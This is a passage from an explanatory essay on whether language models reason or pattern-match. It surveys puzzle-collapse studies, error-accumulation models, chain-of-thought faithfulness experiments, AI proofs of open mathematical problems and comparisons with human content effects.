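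*Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (Beger, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Santa Fe Institute, found a similar problem with visual analogy puzzles. Each puzzle shows coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The researchers asked models, including OpenAI's o3, to state the rule as well as produce the grid. When the researchers described the grids in text, the best models produced about as many correct grids as people did, but their rules relied more often than people's on shortcuts, such as the numbers that stood for the colours. When the models saw images instead, they got far fewer grids right, although many of their rules were still correct. If the models used the rules they stated, accuracy alone overstated their abstract reasoning on text and understated it on images.

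Success on an altered problem is also inconclusive because the altered version may be in the training data. Mirzadeh and colleagues published their templates and questions, so developers have been able to train on them since 2024. A model may also reach the new answer by swapping familiar parts, if its training data still covers that kind of problem. Success is stronger evidence when researchers alter a problem in several unrelated ways and the model changes its answer only when it should.

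### Getting it right every time

Asking each question only once can also hide inconsistency. Suppose a model answers 97% of a set of easy questions correctly when asked once. Researchers then ask each question five times, in slightly different words, and count it as solved only if all five answers are correct. The score falls to 86%.

That looks like the drop expected from models that depend on familiar wording, but random slips could also produce it. A model with a 3% chance of error on every try, whatever the question, would get five tries in a row right only 86% of the time (0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86). Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by comparing several tries at one wording with the same number of tries spread over different wordings. Random slips would lower both scores equally, while a model that depended on the wording would do worse when the wording varied.

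## Tests with longer puzzles and unsolved problems

An altered version of a familiar problem is still close to a model's training data. To test models on less familiar material, researchers have made simple puzzles very long and have tried models on problems that nobody had solved. The reasoning models of early 2025 did badly on the long puzzles, while models from 2026 have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

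### Apple's four puzzles

The best-known study of long puzzles came from a team at Apple in June 2025. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, chose four puzzles that they could enlarge step by step:

- **Tower of Hanoi.** A stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The solver has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one.
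- **Checker Jumping.** Red and blue checkers in a line have to swap sides by sliding forward or jumping over a checker of the other colour.
- **River Crossing.** Actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- **Blocks World.** The solver rearranges stacks of blocks, moving one top block at a time.

The models had to list every move, and a simulator checked the list. A single illegal move failed the whole attempt. The team mainly compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its thinking mode, with counterparts that answer without a long chain of thought. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size.

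On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds scored close to zero on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. Near the size at which a model failed, its chain of thought started to get shorter, although the model had plenty of room to write more.

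The team then put a solution method into the prompt for two of the puzzles. They expected this to help, since following a method should take less work than finding one, but the models failed at about the same puzzle sizes as before. For Checker Jumping, the method was to try possible moves and back up after a dead end, so the models still had to search, which makes their failure less surprising. The Tower of Hanoi result is better evidence because the method there determines every move.

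Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models do not develop a general ability to solve problems beyond a certain level of complexity.

### Output limits, impossible puzzles and missing tools

Replies appeared within days. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), written mostly by Claude Opus, showed that the study had marked models wrong for not solving puzzles that have no solution. River Crossing cannot be solved with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. The Apple team dropped those cases from a later version. They also pointed out that the models already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that takes 11 moves.

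Lawsen also argues that long answers run into the limit on a model's output. At about 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens is enough for 12 disks (40,950 tokens) but not 13 (81,910). He concedes that the models failed well before that point. He suggests that they were stopping early to save space, and cites one that broke off "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early could explain an incomplete list of moves, but not a wrong move near the start. With ten disks, which take 1,023 moves, the first wrong move typically came within about the first 100.

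Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and nearly all the programs worked. He ran too few trials for a firm result. The Apple team pointed out in their own defence that programs for this puzzle are probably in the training data, so a model could write one from memory.

Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, objected that the models tested in that paper could not run code. Without tools, OpenAI's o4-mini failed at River Crossing with five pairs and sometimes classified solvable puzzles as impossible. With Python, it solved a version with 20 pairs and a boat for four. It simulated its first plan, detected that the plan failed, and switched to one that worked. GPT-4o had the same tools but did not detect the error in its plan. These were case studies rather than a large test, but recalling a stored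 program would not explain how o4-mini found and fixed its mistake.

### Small errors over many moves

Khan and colleagues also objected that the study had not calculated how ordinary slips would affect a long answer. This objection matters more for the dispute about reasoning. The Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length. The table shows how often a model would solve the whole puzzle if it had the same chance of getting every move right and never corrected a mistake.

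| Disks | Moves | 99% right per move | 99.9% right per move | 99.99% right per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 0% | 2% | 66% |

A model that gets 99.9% of its moves right would solve 97% of five-disk puzzles but only 2% of 12-disk puzzles, which take many more moves. Its method and its reliability are the same on every move, so a collapse in accuracy does not show that a model lacked a general method.

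Slips also explain why the algorithm did not help, since a model that already knows the method can still make them. They are consistent with the early mistakes too, because a model that gets 1% of moves wrong makes its first mistake at around move 100 on average, whether the puzzle takes 255 moves or 4,095.

Shojaee and colleagues tested one version of this explanation. They had DeepSeek-R1 always choose the most probable token, to check whether it was failing because the software sometimes picked an unlikely one. It failed slightly sooner than before, so unlikely picks were not the main cause. But a model's calculations can also give a wrong token the highest probability, and always choosing the top token doesn't prevent that.

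However, a fixed error rate does not fit the results perfectly. An error rate of 1% would explain first mistakes at around move 100, but a model with that rate would solve only 73% of five-disk puzzles, and Claude solved nearly all of them. The rate must have been lower on short puzzles than on long ones.

### Why the error rate rises

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found one reason. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word at a time and asked for the running total. If "apple" is 12 and "chair" is −5, the total after both is 7. The models did not have to plan anything or remember any facts from training. Qwen3-32B, answering without a chain of thought, was almost perfect on the first word, but within 15 words it had made a mistake in more than half the runs.

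The researchers then edited the conversation record to include wrong totals. The more wrong totals a model saw, the more likely it was to get the next addition wrong, even though they graded only the new addition. They suggest that this comes from training on prediction, because a text with many mistakes is likely to continue with more. If so, the model was continuing a pattern of errors when it should have been adding, a clear case of pattern matching interfering with a procedure.

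Qwen3 models in thinking mode did not have this problem. Reasoning models could also carry out many more steps in a single answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro could do 120 steps with at least 80% of the totals correct, Claude Sonnet 4 could do 432 and GPT-5 could do 2,176. If errors are independent, GPT-5's result implies about one mistake in 10,000 steps and Claude's about one in 2,000. That fivefold difference in error rate would hardly show up in a test of short questions.

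Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose a different mechanism. Each step of these tasks depends on only a few tokens, but attention also lets in a little information from all the others. They suggest that these small disturbances add up as the text gets longer, and that the model writes a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold. Their formula for accuracy on a task of length c has two adjustable numbers: r, the level of noise, and q, roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. When q is 2, it simplifies to

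accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r c²))

With r = 0.00001, accuracy is almost 100% at 100 steps, 67% at 300 and 10% at 1,000. It stays high at first and then drops steeply, as in the Apple study.

They tested the formula on eight tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. In their version of the Tower of Hanoi, they shuffled the disks' labels so a memorised solution would not work, and gave the models a simple rule for choosing the disk to move. Accuracy still collapsed, and the formula fitted the curve well. A constant error rate fitted the data poorly.

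Many formulas with two adjustable numbers can fit a falling curve, so the fit alone is weak evidence about attention. Better evidence comes from their test of a remedy based on their theory. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash label each digit with its place in the number before multiplying, to make it easier to pick out the digit it needed. Flash then did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro with an ordinary prompt.

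The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model was using different methods for numbers of different lengths. The formula fitted when they made the model follow one method. Slips in a single procedure therefore do not explain all errors, even in addition.

### What slips do not explain

In the Apple study, Claude could make around 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but failed at about the fourth move of the 11-move River Crossing puzzle. A model that gets 99.9% of its moves right would get all 11 moves right about 99% of the time. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models had seen few of them. This would support the view that the models depended on familiar examples.

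Another reason, according to Lawsen, is that some puzzles require more work per move. In the Tower of Hanoi, a simple rule gives the next move, but in River Crossing a solver without such a rule has to consider several possible crossings and look ahead. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a puzzle that is as rare as River Crossing but has a simple rule for every move.

Accumulated slips also do not explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles got harder. The models may have been saving space, as Lawsen thinks, or giving up. Nor do slips explain why a model occasionally failed before move 50 with 12 disks after getting past move 100 with 10 disks, though some of that variation could be chance.

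Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismissed the Apple results as a quirk of obsolete models. He told Quanta Magazine in 2026 that models "starting with GPT-5.5 do not suffer from this issue". He gave no new scores for the puzzles and said it would be interesting to revisit them. A large improvement is easy to believe, since GPT-5 was already far ahead of its rivals in the running-total test. Such an improvement would show that the limit was not permanent in reasoning models, but not whether newer models have a better method or just make fewer slips.

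Someone who needs the answer may not care whether a model found it by reasoning or by pattern matching. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports completing a million-step task without a mistake. The study combined several techniques for making long tasks reliable, and was motivated by the Tower of Hanoi, which needs just over a million moves for 20 disks.

### A mirage in small models

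Problems can differ from the training data in ways other than length. For *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), Zhao, Tan and colleagues at Arizona State University trained small models from scratch so that they knew exactly what the training data contained. The main tasks used two operations on strings of letters. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, which turns APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, which turns APPLE into PPLEA. Each problem applied two operations in a row, and the training examples showed the result of the first as a chain of thought.

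| Training examples | Test | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| The same combinations as the test | Familiar combinations | 100% |
| Replace twice; replace, then move; move, then replace | Move twice | 0.01% |
| Replace twice | Replace, then move | 0% |
| Replace twice | Move twice | 0% |

The second row is the most informative. The models had seen "move" as a first step and as a second step, but never as both. They got the first step right but the final answer wrong, although anyone who understood the two operations separately could have combined them.

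The models also failed on strings of three or five letters after training on strings of four, adding or removing letters to reach four. In another test, the researchers trained models on the operations in one order and asked for the other order. The models wrote the steps in the order used in training and still got the right answer, because the order doesn't affect the result (APPLE becomes CCYRN either way). Zhao and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought can be a "brittle mirage" that reproduces patterns from training.

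For these models, that is a fair description. But training on only two operations, in at most three combinations, does little to teach a model that operations can be combined freely. Adding a tiny amount of the missing combination (about 0.015%) to the training data was enough for the models to learn it quickly. The researchers take this as a sign that the models need similar examples. It could also mean that the models had already learned the parts and needed only a few examples to combine them.

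The team trained models from scratch with between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters. The researchers saw similar trends when they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-14B on the letter tasks. These too are far smaller than the leading models, and the training gave them worked steps to copy rather than rewards for correct answers. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot measure how much a question differs from a commercial model's unpublished training data.

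They also prove a theorem that sets an upper limit on a model's error, and the limit rises as the test questions become less like the training examples. A high limit does not mean that the model will make errors. If none of the test questions appeared in training, the limit is at least twice the largest possible error, so it rules out nothing. The same would be true for a model that had learned to add perfectly, if the researchers tested it on new sums. The evidence for the mirage therefore comes from the experiments.

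### Three problems nobody had solved

An open problem is a stricter test than a new combination of letters because its solution cannot be in the training data. Three results from 2026 are especially useful evidence, partly because people played different roles in them.

The unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs that can be exactly one unit apart among n points on a flat surface. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured that arranging the points in a grid was essentially the best option. The number of pairs per point would then grow more slowly than any fixed positive power of n. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had found arrangements with many more pairs, at least n¹⁺ᵟ for some fixed δ above 0, so the conjecture is false.

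The model produced the mathematics "in one shot", according to *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (2026), in which a group of mathematicians simplify the proof. People then used Codex, another OpenAI system, to improve the explanation. The mathematicians checked the proof themselves. When Quanta Magazine asked whether the model had relied on Lean, a program that checks formal proofs line by line, Bubeck replied that humans don't use Lean when they reason.

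Another company's model later found much the same approach. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system that ran Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access through 15 rounds of exploration, carrying partial results and failed attempts between rounds. The system's 22-page draft has the same central structure as OpenAI's solution. The researchers already knew that the conjecture was false, but the run makes it less likely that OpenAI's result was a fluke.

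The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, implies that the number of primes up to n stays very close to a simple estimate. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November 2026 that he and Claude had proved it. By his account, he steered much of the work. He thought of combining two approaches that had worked in a simpler setting, and he guided Claude to the right place to try them. Near the end, Claude got far ahead of him and supplied steps that astonished him.

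They wrote the proof in 17.4 million lines of Lean code. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library confirmed the proof the next day and said they had "full confidence" that it was correct. Alpöge did not publish a version for people to read.

**The invariant subspace problem** is whether every bounded linear operator on a Hilbert space, an infinite-dimensional relative of ordinary space, must keep some smaller closed subspace in place, much as a globe's rotation keeps its axis in place. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic published a counterexample in a five-page paper signed by Claude. An internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the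 invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras.

### What the solutions rule out

These three results cannot have come from lookup, a template for the whole answer, or interpolation between known solutions. The unit distance result is the clearest evidence, because the model did the mathematics without a person guiding each step or a program correcting it. The Riemann proof is harder to credit to the model alone, since Alpöge chose the general approach.

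These results may still come from recombining known methods. Bubeck himself said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* that the unit distance model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". It used existing tools in an area where they seem not to have been used before. Alpöge describes the Riemann proof as a descendant of an older argument that settles a simpler version of the hypothesis. Kambhampati can still call the process approximate retrieval, if retrieval includes finding the right methods and fitting them together into a proof. But human mathematicians also build on known methods, so in that sense most of their work would be approximate retrieval too.

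Successes may also have come from the problems that suited the models best. Erdős posed thousands of questions, as Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* notes, and some were bound to be within reach of known methods. The blog post *OpenAI Model’s Proof of Erdős Unit Distance Problem* (2026) quotes an August 2026 comment by the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who observed that the most notable results by language models tended to be examples or counterexamples. The invariant subspace result fits his description, but the Riemann proof does not. The Riemann proof is also the hardest result to dismiss as a lucky choice of problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who points out that people had named such a proof for decades as the result to watch for.

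Another difference is that a puzzle score measures how often a model succeeds, while proving a theorem takes only one correct proof. In the Apple study, a model that solved a puzzle once in 100 attempts scored 1%. If a model finds a correct proof at the same rate and a checker can recognise it, 300 attempts give a 95% chance of getting one. Models could therefore prove famous theorems while being unreliable at simple tasks.

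The Riemann proof is 17.4 million lines long. If Claude had written each line with 99.9999% accuracy and never corrected anything, the chance that every line was correct would be about one in 36 million. Something must have caught mistakes, most likely the proof checker Lean. The system that proved the hypothesis thus included a model, a mathematician and a proof checker. This fits Kambhampati's view that the software around the models accounts for some of their success, but it does not explain the unit distance proof, which used no proof checker.

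### Parrots, Deep Blue and an "empty triumph"

Aaronson (2026), a computer scientist, revived the 2021 phrase "stochastic parrots" as a joke in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, since something that merely repeats text could hardly have produced the proof. Many readers missed the irony and accused him of belittling the models, so he added a note making fun of the misunderstanding. The joke challenges the popular sense of the phrase, but a correct proof does not settle the 2021 paper's question about meaning.

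Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, compared the achievement with Deep Blue in a post on 22 November 2026. Deep Blue was the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching through huge numbers of possible moves. Marcus relied on Alpöge's statement that the proof would be over 250,000 pages long. Alpöge later called that figure a joke, and Landymore puts the real length at about 60,000 pages.

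Even the smaller figure is extraordinary, but the length of a proof is a poor measure of how much searching went into it, since someone can write a long proof with little searching. The five-page invariant subspace paper, which came out ten days after Marcus's post, shows that AI proofs of major results need not be long. The comparison with Deep Blue is more persuasive as a warning about generality. Deep Blue was the best chess player in the world but could do nothing else. Similarly, success in mathematics, where a program can check every step, does not guarantee success where answers are harder to check.

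De Toffoli and Duede make a different objection in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that mathematicians want a proof to be intelligible so that they can share its ideas and understand why the result is true. A reader who follows such a proof can also believe the theorem without having to trust anyone else. Millions of lines of Lean establish that the Riemann hypothesis is true but provide little of this. Aaronson, who celebrated the result, agrees that mathematicians will not be satisfied until they can explain the ideas themselves, and he expects that to take years.

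Their argument is about what a proof should do for its readers. It does not bear on whether Claude reasoned, because a person can reason correctly and write up the result so badly that nobody can follow it. It also does not apply equally to all three results. Mathematicians have already rewritten the unit distance proof in a form they can teach, and the invariant subspace paper is short enough for a specialist to read in full.

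## Whether the written steps are the reasoning

A reasoning model's chain of thought often reads like a person's working, complete with "wait" and corrected mistakes. Many people say that these models reason mainly because they have seen such text. They may be relying on any of three claims:

- Writing the steps improves the answers.
- The steps improve the answers because of what they say.
- The steps report how the model reached its answer.

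Evidence for one of these is not automatically evidence for the next.

### When steps help

Writing steps helps a great deal in mathematics and very little on many other tests. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) compared three models with and without written steps. The steps raised scores by an average of about 61 percentage points on GSM8K, but by only 3 on MMLU and 1 on a set of science questions. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports that when Llama 3.1 8B wrote steps first, its score rose from 0% to 66% on arithmetic problems with several operations, but it did worse at recommending movies.

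Some tasks seem to be impossible without written steps. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to multiply. It was almost perfect with steps, but without them it began to struggle at three-digit numbers and failed completely on larger ones. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) of Google DeepMind argue in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that a long enough sequential calculation has to pass through the written tokens. According to theorems in *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), a model without its chain of thought can do no better than guess on the most strictly sequential tasks, regardless of its training.

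### Steps from the wrong maze

Kambhampati's group tested whether the steps have to be right by training small networks from scratch to find a path through a maze of 30 by 30 squares (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond Semantics*). A standard path-finding program solved 500,000 mazes and logged the squares it considered. One network learned to write the log and then the path. A second was trained on shuffled logs, so each maze had its own correct path but another maze's log. A third learned to write only the path.

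The table shows how often each network found a valid path. The researchers report results for the path-only network only when it was trained on corridor mazes.

| Training mazes | Test mazes | Path only | Correct logs | Swapped logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridors | Corridors | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Corridors | Caves | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Scattered walls | Scattered walls | – | 56.2% | 89.1% |
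| Scattered walls | Caves | – | 62.1% | 95.4% |

The networks trained on swapped logs never wrote a valid log for the maze they were given, yet they did at least as well as the others in all four rows. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct paths widened the gap between correct answers and valid logs. The accuracy of the network trained on correct logs of mazes with scattered walls rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its correct paths that came with a valid log fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

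So a network can benefit from writing steps that have nothing to do with the problem, but a network trained on correct steps may still use them. Swapped logs contain no information about the path, so a network trained on them has to find it some other way. When the network trained on correct logs of corridor mazes produced a correct path, its log was also flawless 97.7% of the time, under a check that rejected a log for a single illegal operation.

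Valmeekam and colleagues also tried swapping only some of the logs. Accuracy dipped, then recovered as the share of swapped logs approached 100%. They conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. But if the networks had always ignored the content of the logs, a few wrong logs should have done little harm, so the dip might also mean that networks trained mostly on correct logs do use that content.

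### Dots in place of words

Irrelevant steps might help because every extra token lets the network do more computation. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, tested this by replacing the steps with a row of dots. In one task, a small transformer had to say whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero if you add each column of digits separately and keep only the last digit of each total. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three do, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both end in 0. The network reached 100% accuracy with dots before the answer but failed without them, even with five times as much training. On a second task it reached 94% with dots.

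The network could do this by using the position of each dot to add one pair of numbers, and then checking all the pairs at once for a third number that completes the sum. This works only if the task splits into parts that don't depend on each other, so dots can't replace a long calculation in which each step needs the previous result. During training, the network also had to see worked examples that split the task this way, and ordinary step-by-step examples were not enough.

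Wei and colleagues found no benefit from dots in 2022, but some large models can now use them without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on short systems of equations from 31% to 61% by putting dots between the question and the answer. They could recover the intermediate values from the model's internal activity at the dots in 82% to 94% of cases across four kinds of task. Copying this activity from one system of equations to another changed the answer about 35% of the time, but changed it to the first system's answer only 6% of the time. DeepSeek V3 was working through intermediate values that did not appear in its output.

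### Steps with little effect

Real chains of thought contain both useful and idle steps. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measured the effect of each step on the answers of eight open models. (This is not the Zhao who trained small models on strings of letters.) They slightly changed the numbers in a step, made the model answer immediately, and recorded how much the probability of its original answer changed. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too, because a step may look unnecessary only when earlier ones already give the answer away. A step's score is the average size of the two changes:

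score = ½ (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|)

If changing a step lowers the probability from 90% to 80% in the first test and from 40% to 20% in the second, the step's score is 0.15. Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if its score is 0.005 or less. On a set of competition mathematics problems, nearly 60% of the steps from Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron 3 Super. Some decorative steps were checks that the model did not follow, even when doing so would have corrected an error.

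The researchers then deleted steps from Nemotron's chains of thought and had it answer again. The model kept most of its accuracy when they removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps, but lost accuracy quickly when they removed the highest-scoring ones. The study is therefore equally good evidence that some steps matter and that many don't. The researchers call their method approximate and say it mainly suits mathematics.

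Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) found in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* that readers can't easily tell which steps matter. They had the model continue 50 times from each point in a chain of thought and counted how often it reached its original answer. In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the set-up, which had no effect. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, which raised the chance of its final answer from about 52% to 94% because it led the model to find a wrong sign. Other language models that were asked to pick out the important steps from the text did much worse than the best result the measurements allowed.

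However, this method can miss necessary steps because it compares each step with what the model would have written otherwise. If a model solving the cafeteria problem always writes 23 − 20 = 3, that step scores about zero, even if the model could not get the answer without it. The same problem affects another of their conclusions. When a small model's thinking mode was switched on, the share of responses that were already likely to end correctly at the first step rose from 24% to 61%. Du and colleagues take this to mean that the model had effectively solved those problems before it began to write. But the continuations they counted include the rest of the chain of thought, so the model may instead have reliably solved them in writing.

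### When changing a step changes the answer

A more direct test is to change a written step and see whether the answer changes to match. Zhu and colleagues did this with long multiplication. To compute 8493 × 7, the model first multiplies 3 by 7 and carries 2. When they changed the carried digit to 4, the model went on to write 59471 instead of 59451, which is the result the altered carry implies. Deleting all the words from the steps, leaving only numbers and symbols, did not make the model less accurate. Zhu and colleagues compare the written numbers to variables in a computer program, which store values for later use.

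The model did not use every number it wrote. When multiplying by 1000, it copied the other number and ignored an altered carry.

In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests on 12 models and found that the result depends on the task. In one task, the model fills in a checklist about a chemistry student's answer and adds up the marks. In another, it traces a short program line by line and gives the output. The table shows how often the answers of the largest model, Qwen3-235B, agreed with its own steps and with steps the researchers had edited.

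| Task | Agreed with its own steps | Agreed with edited steps |
|---|---|---|
| Marking chemistry | 83% | 83% |
| Tracing a program | 74% | 17% |

The difference probably arose because the model could still see the program and work out the output directly, whereas it needed the checklist to get the mark. Somov and colleagues conclude that such steps are "influential context rather than stable causal mediators". They count ignoring an edit as a failure, which is reasonable if a teacher or doctor has corrected the steps and expects the model to comply. It is less clearly a failure of reasoning, because a careful person who noticed that a trace contradicted the program would ignore the trace too. Somov and colleagues also switched off the Qwen models' reasoning mode, so the results may not apply to long chains of thought.

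The content of the steps therefore does affect some answers, most clearly when the model has no easier way to get them.

### Whether the steps report the process

Written steps can affect an answer without being a complete or accurate report of how the model found it. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls a chain of thought faithful if it reflects the intermediate information that the model relied on. Researchers often test this by adding a hint about the answer to the prompt. If the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful chain of thought should mention it. Brauer and colleagues summarise one such study of reasoning models, by Chen and colleagues. The models mentioned the hints they had used at rates that were often below 20%, though much higher in some settings.

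There is also evidence that written steps can track the model's calculation. When Brauer and colleagues had DeepSeek V3 write out its solutions to the equations, each intermediate value appeared in its internal activity just before the model wrote it down. With dots in place of written steps, the values were spread across the row of dots.

Even then, a chain of thought shows only some of what the model does. Claude 3.5 Haiku added numbers by combining an estimate with a memorised last digit. If a model that adds this way writes "carry the 1" while solving a longer problem, it misdescribes how it did the sum, but its next step may still use the total it writes down. *State over Tokens* (2025) makes a related distinction between the tokens, which carry the state of a calculation from one step to the next, and the meaning an English reader finds in them.

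People's explanations of their own thinking can also be wrong, as the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in their 1977 paper "Telling more than we can know". But a person usually explains a decision after making it, while a model writes its chain of thought before the answer, so working on paper is a closer comparison. Someone who multiplies on paper uses the digits they have written, which makes the page part of the calculation. The page is still a poor record of what happened in the person's head, since it doesn't show, for example, how they remembered that 7 × 9 is 63.

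### "Stop anthropomorphizing"

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue that people should stop calling the steps reasoning at all. Their position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, says that the name is wishful, has little evidence behind it, creates false confidence and misleads researchers. Besides the maze experiments, they cite DeepSeek's first reasoning model, which mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek retrained it to write more readable steps, and by their account this made its answers less accurate. They also report an experiment in which people who could not check the answers themselves were more likely to accept wrong ones if they saw the model's steps. They recommend checking the solution instead of reading the steps.

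They accept that the steps improve answers, and they don't say that the steps can never have a meaning people can understand, only that nobody should rely on it. They ask whether the steps lead to the solution in a logical way, "other than just changing the conditional distribution of the next token". No written step could meet that condition, because a step can only affect a model's answer by changing the probabilities of later tokens. The altered carry that led to 59471 worked this way too. A better test is whether the probabilities change in the way the step's content implies, as they did in that case.

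Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that a model is unlikely to describe its reasoning step by step before answering, because that would be much harder than guessing the solution. He compares the steps to mumbling to jog one's memory. This is plausible for a question that a model can answer at once. But guessing is harder than writing the steps when multiplying large numbers, since the model that Zhu and colleagues trained could write the steps but could not guess the product.

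Sébastien Bubeck takes the opposite view, that OpenAI's model reasons as a person would. Citing the unit distance proof as evidence, he told the magazine, "We have released the chain of thought." But OpenAI had released a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of Codex. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all keep their models' raw chains of thought private, so outsiders can't edit or delete steps in them to see what happens. Finding a proof that hard may well require written steps, but neither the proof's correctness nor a rewritten summary can show that those steps reflect the model's process.

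### What follows for each label

If the written steps help a model but don't reliably show how it reached its answer, people can't conclude that it reasoned just because its chain of thought reads like good reasoning. They need other evidence, such as an edit to the steps that changes the answer in the right way, or a result the model could not have reached without the steps.

A chain of thought that misdescribes how a model reached its answer doesn't show that the model was pattern matching. DeepSeek V3 solved equations through a series of hidden intermediate values, which is closer to what people usually mean by reasoning than to recalling an answer. A perfectly faithful chain of thought wouldn't rule out pattern matching either, because a model could rely on every step it writes and still choose each one by its resemblance to the training data.

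## How people compare

People, like language models, stumble when a problem keeps its logic but changes its subject matter. Psychologists call these content effects and have studied them since the 1960s. Those who say that a language model merely matches patterns usually assume that people do something better. Researchers have now given people and language models the same questions.

### Essays, professors and four cards

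Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, compare two arguments:

- Every student reads. Some readers write essays. So some students write essays.
- Every student reads. Some readers are professors. So some students are professors.

Neither conclusion follows, because the readers who write essays might all be non-students, and so might the professors. People often accept the first argument anyway because its conclusion is believable, but they are much less likely to accept the second. This effect is called belief bias. In a 1983 experiment, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time.

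The psychologist Peter Wason devised a harder test, the Wason selection task. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show D, F, 3 and 7. The rule is that if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other. Which cards do you have to turn over to find out whether the rule is true?

Only a card that pairs a D with a number other than 3 would break the rule, so the cards to turn over are the D and the 7. Most people choose the D, but many also choose the 3, which can't break the rule whatever is on its other side.

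In another version, each card stands for a person in a bar, with their drink on one side and their age on the other. The rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be 21 or older. Many more people get this version right, although it has the same structure.

| Letters and numbers | Drinks and ages | Turn it over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Beer | Yes | The number might not be 3; the drinker might be under 21 |
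| F | Soda | No | The rule doesn't apply |
| 3 | 25 | No | Any letter, or any drink, is allowed |
| 7 | 16 | Yes | There might be a D, or a beer, on the other side |

*Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions* reports that only five of the first 128 students solved the card task when Wason gave them a version with letters and numbers. Another 46% chose exactly the two cards that matched the rule's wording. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, the journal version of Lampinen and colleagues' study, reports that very few people got the task completely right even when Wason later warned them, with examples, against reading the rule backwards. In another experiment, fewer than half of a group of mathematics students and academic mathematicians solved it.

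Someone who always applied one general procedure to "if" rules would do equally well whether the rule was about letters or beer. People's results look more like those of the imaginary model that could answer questions about cats but not about borps.

### The same effects in models

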